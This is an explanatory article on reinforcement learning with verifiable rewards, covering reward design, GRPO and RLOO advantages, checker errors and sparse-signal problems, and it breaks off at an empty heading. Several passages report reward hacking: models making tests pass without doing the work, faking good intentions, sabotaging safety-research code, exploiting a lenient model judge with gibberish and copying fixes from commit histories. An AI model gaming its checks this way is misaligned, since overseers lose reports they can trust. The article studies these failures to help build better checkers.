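# Rewarding only solved tasks and penalising malformed output in reinforcement learning for language models

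## How a reward score changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that produce those probabilities, and so changes how likely the model is to write a given text.

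Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older practice, takes its scores from a reward model. This is a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, that estimates how much a person would like a new answer. Some tasks, such as arithmetic problems with known answers and code that can be tested, don't need this estimate. In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI replaced the reward model with a checking program and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifiably correct answer scored 10 and an incorrect one scored 0.

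### The training loop

One pass through the loop has six steps.

1. **Prompt.** The training program draws a task from a dataset.
2. **Group of rollouts.** The model produces several rollouts for that task. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first token to last, including any calls to tools such as a code interpreter. Rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities. All the rollouts for one task form a group.
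3. **Checker.** A program extracts the answer from each rollout and decides whether it is correct.
4. **Score.** A reward rule turns the checker's verdict into a number.
5. **Advantage.** The training program subtracts a baseline from the score, roughly what the model usually gets on this task. The remainder is the advantage.
6. **Update.** The training program shifts the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

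The loop then repeats with the changed model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is about 5.3 million rollouts to mark, which is why the checker has to be automatic.

In symbols, the core of the update for one task $x$ with $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

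Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, produces rollout $y_i$. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes that rollout more likely. The advantage $A_i$ multiplies this direction, so its sign determines whether the update makes the rollout more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Practical versions also limit how far the model can change in one update or over the whole run. The reward designer influences the update through $A_i$.

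### Scoring a mathematics task and a coding task

A prompt might ask for the average speed, in kilometres per hour, of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. The answer is 72. The prompt also tells the model to put its final answer in a box, a standard element of mathematical typesetting. That instruction is a format rule, which requires the output to have a particular structure.

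A terminal reward is a score given once, at the end of the rollout, and only if the whole task is solved. A rollout that boxes 72 gets 1. One that sets up the division correctly but boxes 74 gets 0, the same as one that boxes 5,000. To distinguish the last two, a designer could give the near miss partial credit, which is a score between failure and success for an attempt that is partly right, such as 0.5. A rollout that ends with "so the train averages 72 kilometres per hour" and no box is malformed, meaning that it breaks the format rule, whether or not its answer is correct. A format penalty is a fixed negative score for malformed output, such as −0.5.

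Suppose a coding task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the checker has ten tests. One rollout produces a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. This fails when the largest number is repeated, and the program passes eight of the ten tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways to score such a program. The binary reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so this program gets 0. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed, so it gets 0.8. A format rule for this task might require the program to be in a marked code block and use a given function name.

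Penalties used in practice can be large. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer received +10, and a response that hit the length limit before finishing received −10. Format checks are also a kind of verifiable reward. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists them alongside answer matching and code execution, since a simple program can check all three.

### From scores to advantages

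A score of 1 is hard to interpret without knowing what the model usually scores on the task. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before 2024 and the one used in *Tulu 3*, gets this baseline from a critic, an additional model that learns to predict scores. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. Two newer methods drop the critic and compare rollouts within a group instead.

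DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ is the mean of all $G$ scores. Their standard deviation, $\sigma$, is the square root of the average of the $G$ squared distances from $\bar r$.

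REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is an estimator from 2019 that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to the training of language models on human preferences. It subtracts the mean score of the *other* rollouts and does not rescale:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The baseline leaves out the rollout's own score because a baseline that does not depend on the rollout reduces noise in the update without biasing it.

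Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the train problem and only one boxes 72. The scores are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. GRPO gives the success a weight of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx +2.65$ and each failure a weight of $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. The seven negative weights add up to about −2.65, which balances the positive one. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) RLOO compares each score with the average of the other seven. That average is 0 for the success, which gets +1, and 1/7 for each failure, which gets about −0.14.

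| Successes out of eight | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | RLOO, each success | RLOO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |

With either method, the rare outcome gets the large advantage, so training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task and just as strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one.

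Within each row, the GRPO figures are the RLOO figures times a constant, about 2.65 in the first row and 1.75 in the second. The two methods therefore give the rollouts for a task the same relative weights, but differ in how much each task counts against the others. Bay and Yearick (2026) work out this difference exactly for right-or-wrong scores in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The GRPO update for a task equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. If that difference is the same size for both groups, the group with one success moves the model about two-thirds as far as the evenly split group (0.33 against 0.50). Without the division by $\sigma$, the factor becomes $\sigma^2$, and the group with one success gets less than half the weight of the evenly split group (0.11 against 0.25).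 Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias and remove the division.

Both formulas subtract an average of the group's scores, so only differences within the group matter. Adding 5 to all eight scores also raises the mean by 5, which leaves every advantage unchanged. Scoring success as 1 and failure as 0 is therefore equivalent to scoring success as 0 and failure as −1. This also means that a score of 0 can act as a penalty. In the example, every rollout that scored 0 got a negative advantage because another rollout in its group scored higher. If all the rollouts in a group score the same (a zero-advantage group), the group contributes no reward gradient.

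Multiplying the scores changes the values RLOO produces but not those GRPO produces. With the *Tulu 3* reward of 10 instead of 1, GRPO would still produce +2.65 and −0.38, because it divides by the standard deviation, which also grows tenfold. RLOO would produce +10 and −1.43.

When the score comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. A false start in a correct solution therefore gets +2.65 like the rest of the solution, and sound reasoning gets a negative advantage if the rollout omits the box. Because the training program can't identify which tokens caused the score, it relies on averages over many rollouts, in which good steps appear more often among successes than among failures.

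The original form of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A failure with an advantage of −0.38 puts a weight of about −0.0019 on each token if it is 200 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 2,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues point out that this penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, and argue that it causes part of the growth in response length often seen during training.

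### The two-part reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The habit of scoring correctness and format side by side owes much to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek started from a base model, one that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions, and went straight to GRPO without first showing it worked examples. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and answers afterwards, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The reward had two terms:

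$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy reward} + \text{format reward}$$

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the accuracy reward for mathematics came from comparing the final answer with the known one, and the accuracy reward for competition code came from a compiler and a set of test cases. A format reward with equal weight went to outputs with their reasoning inside the designated tags. The paper's introduction leaves out this format reward and describes the signal as based solely on correct final answers. During training, average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

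A bonus for good format and a penalty for bad format have the same effect when rewards are compared within a group. Scoring correct tags 1 and broken ones 0 creates the same difference as scoring them 0 and −1, so the R1-Zero scheme amounts to a format penalty as large as the reward for a correct answer. If each term is worth 1, a wrong answer in correct tags scores the same as a correct answer outside them, provided the checker can still read the correct one.

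Other projects copied the format reward, often with an adjustable weight. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines the score as accuracy plus $\lambda$ times format. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names three replication projects that kept a format reward, but found no rigorous experiment showing that it helped. The survey also notes that in one of these projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero, the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 steps. Some later recipes left it out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) scores only correctness, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration.

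### Why a checker needs a format

Format still matters when the reward has no format term, because the checker is an ordinary program that has to find the answer before it can compare it with 72. The answer may be buried in several hundred words of working that contain a dozen other numbers. Requiring the model to put its final answer in a box solves this, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives that reason for the requirement, "enabling reliable rule-based verification". For code, the checker must separate the program from the surrounding commentary before it can run anything.

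Extraction can also be looser. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, *Tulu 3* took the last number in the response as the answer. This fails when another number follows the answer. If a response ends "72 kilometres per hour, comfortably above the limit of 60", the program extracts 60 instead of 72. For the harder MATH collection, *Tulu 3* found that models often ignored the required format even when given examples, so it used an extractor that looks for the answer in three different ways. On some models this raised reported scores by up to 10 points over strict extraction, because the program found more of the correct answers, not because the models had become better at mathematics.

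A missed answer lowers a reported score, and in training it can also push the model away from a correct solution. If a second of the eight attempts had also reached 72 but stated it in a sentence instead of a box, a checker that reads only boxes would score it 0, and GRPO would give it an advantage of −0.38. With a checker that found the answer, both correct attempts would get +1.73.

### What the designer has to settle

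A designer must first decide what counts as solved and estimate how often the checker will be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error, rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones, and a rule that reduces one can easily increase the other. The designer also needs to estimate how many groups of attempts will contain differences in score at the model's present level, because the model learns from those differences. Another decision is whether to give partial credit to a program that passes eight tests out of ten, or to an answer of 74 when the correct answer is 72. The designer must also decide how heavily to penalise a missing answer box compared with a wrong answer, and how to detect nonsense in a correctly formatted box. If the average score rises, the designer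 needs to check whether the model has improved at the task or only at the format, and whether the gain appears in a single attempt or in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

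## Deciding when a task counts as solved

The definition of success that a checker applies depends on the type of task. A checker can compare a mathematics answer with a reference or run a program on tests, but both methods still require choices about what counts as correct. When the model acts as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the checker inspects the final state of the environment, such as a database or a code repository.

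### Mathematics answers

The simplest comparison is a string match. If the reference answer to the train problem is "72", the checker accepts "72" and rejects "72.0" and "360/5". A symbolic checker tests whether the two answers are equal as mathematical expressions, so it accepts all three. It can still fail when equality depends on context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 90° and 0.5π, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A model judge, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference, can often handle these cases.

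Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and used GPT-4o to label models' responses as correct or incorrect, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one strong model. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only about 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

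Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Across 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answer forms that the checker was supposed to handle. Changing a checker's settings may therefore help more than writing a more sophisticated comparison.

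A model judge can also recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. Huang and colleagues used a small language model this way while training a 7-billion-parameter model, which then averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

### Programs and agent tasks

Besides passing every test, a program usually has to stay within a time limit and sometimes a memory limit. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a reward of this kind for competitive programming, with hundreds of tests per problem on average. The time limit excludes programs that are correct but too slow. For example, a program that finds the second-largest number in a list by comparing every pair gives correct answers, but could take days on a list of ten million numbers. A good program can also time out on an overloaded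 machine and be wrongly marked as a failure.

The tests need to stay hidden from the model. If the prompt shows all ten tests for the second-largest function, a program can pass them by looking up ten stored outputs.

SWE-bench is an agent benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software. The model gets the text of a report and the code repository as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the checker then runs two sets of hidden tests on the changed repository. The first set contains tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The second contains tests that pass both before and after a proper fix, which detect damage to the rest of the software.

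Other agent tasks need both kinds of check. If an agent has to refund one customer's order, the checker should look in the database for the refund and confirm that no other order has changed. It should not accept the agent's closing message as evidence of the refund.

A correct final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A designer who wants to train problem-solving has to remove such solutions from the environment or check the agent's steps as well as the final state.

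### How each error changes what training reinforces

Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct attempts that the checker rejects (its false-negative rate) and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong attempts that it accepts (its false-positive rate). With scores of 1 and 0, a correct attempt scores $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, uses $J$ to describe how much of the learning signal survives those errors. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, correct and wrong attempts score the same on average, and when it is below 0, wrong attempts score higher.

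In this example, a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task that it solves a quarter of the time. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean score, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Checker | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 250 of 250 | 0 of 750 | +0.750 | −0.250 |
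| Rejects 14% of correct work | 215 of 250 | 0 of 750 | +0.645 | −0.215 |
| Accepts 14% of wrong work | 250 of 250 | 105 of 750 | +0.645 | −0.215 |

Both faulty checkers have a $J$ of 0.86 and weaken the average signal by the same amount, but they differ in which attempts training makes more likely. Every attempt reinforced with the second checker is correct, while 105 of the 355 attempts reinforced with the third (30%) are wrong. On a harder task that the model solves only 5% of the time, the third checker would accept 50 correct attempts and 133 wrong ones, so 73% of the reinforced attempts would be wrong.

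Random errors largely average out over many attempts. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with accurate rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the model can learn the pattern. If the 105 accepted wrong programs all use the same trick, that trick earns the full positive advantage every time and becomes more common. A pattern of wrong rejections usually does less harm. If the checker rejects fractions, the model learns to write decimals and keeps its correct reasoning. The harm is greater when the checker rejects every form of an answer that the model can produce, because correct attempts then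 earn no more reward than wrong ones.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), by Egashira and colleagues, tested this on arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the checker. With an accurate checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted responses containing a trigger, the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, as Gupta and Joshi report. When the trigger was instead a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the score and how often the model produced it at the start. The paper concludes that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts which outcome occurs.

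Weak tests do not always lead to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared rewarding a small coding model on basic Python problems using the original tests with rewarding it on the same problems using a much larger additional set. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the original tests rewarded programs with real bugs and inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly differed. The wrong programs that passed evidently did not teach this model a way to exploit the tests, although a stronger model might find one.

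### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI's audits show how often carefully prepared tests reject correct work. The audits covered benchmarks for finished models, not training rewards. Training tasks taken from repositories in the same way could have the same faults, but the audits did not measure how many do.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them. This share applies only to the audited tasks, which were difficult for a strong model. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

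In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description didn't ask for. One description asked for a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that had fixed three problems.

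A model can sometimes pass such tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. Rewarding a model in training for passing a test like this would favour remembering or guessing the original fix over repairing the software in another valid way.

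OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). Reviewers found strict tests, incomplete or misleading prompts, and tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this last problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, which suggests that an audit by AI agents alone can miss tests that are too lenient, the error that matters more for training.

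### Gaming the checker

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic knew were vulnerable. The model learned to make the tests report success without doing the tasks. It also began to misbehave in unrelated settings, including by feigning good intentions and sabotaging code for safety research. The misbehaviour spread much less when Anthropic told the model in the training prompts that exploiting the tests was acceptable. Because Anthropic told the model how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover such exploits unaided.

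Model judges also have weaknesses. Huang and colleagues trained a judge further on labelled examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning, the model being trained began to output a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which this judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while the quality of the answers, as marked by GPT-4o, fell sharply. The reward and the quality did not diverge in this way with a judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

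The choice between an all-or-nothing reward and partial credit affects how much reward a model can get by cheating. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who released the coding model DeepCoder in 2025, rewarded only programs that passed all the tests sampled for a problem. They said partial rewards can teach a model to print memorised answers to public tests or to handle only the easy cases, a reason that VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* also reports. A program that prints the answers to three of ten tests would get 0.3 under a pass-rate reward and nothing under DeepCoder's rule. This argument is about incentives, and controlled comparisons are needed to establish whether pass-rate rewards lead to worse models.

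Requiring a program to pass every test makes faulty tests more harmful. For problems with many tests, DeepCoder used the 15 most challenging, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. If each of 15 tests had an independent 1% chance of failing a correct program, the checker would reject about 14% of correct programs, since $1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$. Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets gave misleading rewards and destabilised training, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This filter would not catch the `get_annotation` fault, because the official solution uses the expected name.

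### Auditing a checker by hand

The reward curve doesn't reliably reveal these errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data available to a training program is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, so someone has to judge a sample of attempts independently. The following procedure takes a few days for a typical dataset and combines methods from the studies above.

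1. Write down what counts as solved, then compare this with the prompt and the tests. Mark every requirement that the tests enforce and the prompt leaves out.

2. Run the reference solution, which must pass. For mathematics, also try rewrites with the same meaning, as Xin did: 72.0, 360/5, 72 with a full stop, 72 with its unit. For code, write a second solution that uses a different method and different internal names.

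3. Submit work that must fail. This includes an empty answer, a single bracket, gibberish, a program that always returns the same value, and the correct solution with one bug added. For an agent task, submit the environment unchanged.

4. Sample about 1,000 rollouts from the model that is to be trained and run the checker on them. Draw 100 accepted and 100 rejected rollouts at random, hide the verdicts, and have two people judge each one.

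5. Estimate the error rates. Suppose the checker accepted 300 rollouts and rejected 700, and the reviewers find 10 wrong among the 100 accepted and 5 correct among the 100 rejected. Scaled up, that is 30 wrong rollouts accepted and 35 correct ones rejected, out of 695 wrong and 305 correct overall. So $\rho^+$ is about 4%, $\rho^-$ about 11%, and $J$ about 0.84. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 still leaves room for a rate of up to about 3% in that group.

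6. Group the errors by cause and ask of each whether the model could produce it on purpose. Repair repeatable wrong acceptances first, however rare they are, and remove tasks whose tests can't be repaired. Then repeat steps 2 to 5 on the repaired checker, in case the repair has traded one kind of error for the other.

7. Schedule the same review for rollouts from later in training, when the model may have found outputs that were absent from the first sample.

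## Checking whether a reward for solved tasks alone gives any signal

Even an accurate checker gives no training signal if every rollout in a group gets the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task, so every rollout failed and the reward never updated the model. Sampling some attempts before training would have revealed the problem.

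### How often a group carries no signal

Suppose the model solves a task with probability $p$ and each group contains $G$ rollouts. The rollouts are independent, because the model starts each one afresh from the same prompt. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all of them succeed with probability $p^G$. With a reward of 1 or 0, the chance of a zero-advantage group is the sum of the two:

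$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 5$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 77% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 85% | 53% |

A quicker estimate works when successes are rare. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of a group containing a rare solution is at most $G$ times the probability of that solution. If the model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, at most 0.16% of groups of 16 will contain a success. If the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, the probability can be exactly zero, and then no group size helps.

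The signal is strongest on tasks of medium difficulty, because a task's average RLOO update is scaled by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model solves half its attempts, and about 0.05 when it solves 5% or 95% of them. The difference is smaller with GRPO, but it remains.

A dataset that suits the model at the start therefore becomes less useful as training succeeds. If the success rate on a task rises from 50% to 95%, the share of groups of 16 attempts that give no signal rises from almost zero to 44%. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of prompts the model answered correctly every time kept growing during a large mathematics run.

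Groups in which every rollout fails may harm training more than groups in which every rollout succeeds. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This doesn't establish that those problems lowered performance, since a better model will also have fewer of them.

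### Why long tasks start near zero

The model earns a terminal reward only if it gets every necessary step right. If a task takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task in $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of attempts. With a hundred steps, the figure is 0.6%.

Agent tasks can easily be this long. Hou, Liu and colleagues report in *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) that a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns per attempt on their software tasks. If a model got each turn right 95% of the time, an 84-turn attempt would succeed about 1.3% of the time, and about 81% of groups of 16 attempts would give no signal. To raise the success rate back to 36%, the model would need to get 98.8% of its turns right. This arithmetic treats every error as fatal, but real agents can notice and undo some of them.

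A group of failures can also contain work that is nearly right. In one example from Hou and colleagues, an attempt to fix a division-by-zero bug passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests written for the bug. It scored 0, as did every other attempt in its group.

### What theory predicts about GRPO

Mroueh derived how the success rate on a single task changes when GRPO training runs in rounds. The result is easiest to read in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

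$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate of the starting model, and $p_n$ is the rate after round $n$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so a model that sometimes succeeds ends up with a higher success rate than it started with. If the starting rate is zero, it stays at zero.

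The derivation relies on the strong assumption that each round finds the best possible policy for its objective, with no limit on how far the model moves in one update. It also uses the true success rate, whereas a training program has only an estimate from each group. A task with a success rate of 0.1% therefore improves in theory, but in practice 98% of its groups of 16 contain no success. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the success rate converges. In Mroueh's calculation with $\beta = 5$ and a starting rate of 0.1%, it never does.

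Mroueh tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, with groups of 16. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it hardly changed on questions that the model had never solved. These results match the direction the theory predicts, but the improvement is much smaller than predicted. At the experiment's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the model should become nearly certain to solve almost every question on which it had any measurable success rate. The theory also treats each task separately, so it can't represent a model that learns something on one task and uses it on another.

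### Sampling more attempts

One remedy is to increase $G$, which *CoScale-RL* (2026) recommends for difficult problems, together with a lower learning rate. At $p = 1\%$, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group reduces the share of groups without a signal from 85% to 53%, but it also quadruples the number of rollouts. Four separate groups of 16 have the same 53% chance of containing no success, because they also total 64 rollouts. A task with a success rate of 0.1% needs 1,000 rollouts per success on average, whatever the group size.

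*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives larger groups of rollouts to harder prompts instead of using one group size for all. This saves rollouts on tasks where a smaller group would already contain both successes and failures, but each success on a hard task still takes as many rollouts as before.

More random sampling did not substitute for extra rollouts in the *POPE* experiments (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026). These used mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Adding a bonus for varied output left that share about the same, as did loosening the limit on updates that make a token more likely, though both changes made the model's output increasingly random. Rewarding the model for at least one success among $k$ attempts also failed, and larger values of $k$ gave worse results.

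### Resampling until groups are mixed

Yu and colleagues discarded uninformative groups, a method they call dynamic sampling. The training program samples 16 rollouts for each prompt, drops every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the update then contributes a reward gradient.

The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50% when dynamic sampling was added as the last in a series of changes to GRPO. This was the largest gain in the series, but the experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would have added on its own or earlier in the series.

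The extra computation depends on how many groups the program throws away. With groups of 16, it has to sample about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps at $p = 5\%$, 6.7 at $p = 1\%$ and 63 at $p = 0.1\%$. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and because the longest responses determine how long a batch takes anyway. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step, and the model improved less with it than without it after about step 75. The paper attributes the smaller improvement to correct responses being removed from within a group. DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, so either this explanation is wrong or the implementation differed, and the result is weak evidence against the original method.

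Dynamic sampling makes better use of tasks that the model can sometimes solve. It does little for the hardest tasks, as *Reinforce-Ada* points out, because with a fixed group size the program discards nearly all their groups.

### Choosing tasks and adding easier ones

Selecting tasks by difficulty before training avoids some of this waste. If a designer keeps only tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%, at least 81% of groups of 16 will contain both successes and failures at the start. Measuring success rates takes compute, and the designer has to repeat it as the model changes. The selection also removes the tasks that the model most needs to learn. Qu and colleagues found that their model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in the DAPO training set, so a strict filter would discard most of that dataset.

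Training on easier tasks can instead help a model learn the hard ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a synthetic puzzle. The model gets a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version has ten arms of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, so GRPO, run in groups of five and without dividing by the standard deviation, had no correct answers to reinforce.

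Three more elaborate methods also stayed at zero:

- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the success rate of continuations sampled from that point. No continuation succeeded, so every step scored zero.
- Rewarding Progress scores steps with continuations from a second model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. These gave non-zero scores to 50–60% of steps, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters or words.
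- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages at least one success among several attempts. It became unstable, or stayed stable and learned nothing.

Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods, which may have introduced errors. However, all the methods worked on a small star graph with three arms of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

Changing the training data did work. When half the puzzles had five arms of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard version with the same algorithm and terminal reward. Very easy puzzles did not help. When the easy half consisted of stars with only two arms, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the easy half had arms of only two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases the training reward levelled off around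 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half. A mixture of all four kinds of puzzle also worked, so the designer did not need to know in advance which difficulty would transfer.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result on mathematics. They combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the share of hard problems solved rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Using problems with a 60% success rate gave even worse results. They attribute this to interference, in which updates from problems that already earn reward dominate, and improvement on those problems slows improvement on the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem delayed learning much more than a related one.

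The two results are compatible if transfer depends on shared skills. A small star and a large star need the same search procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common. This favours starting with smaller versions of the target task, such as a repair in one file before a repair across five, over easy tasks of a different kind. Neither study tested this on agent tasks.

### Hints and worked examples

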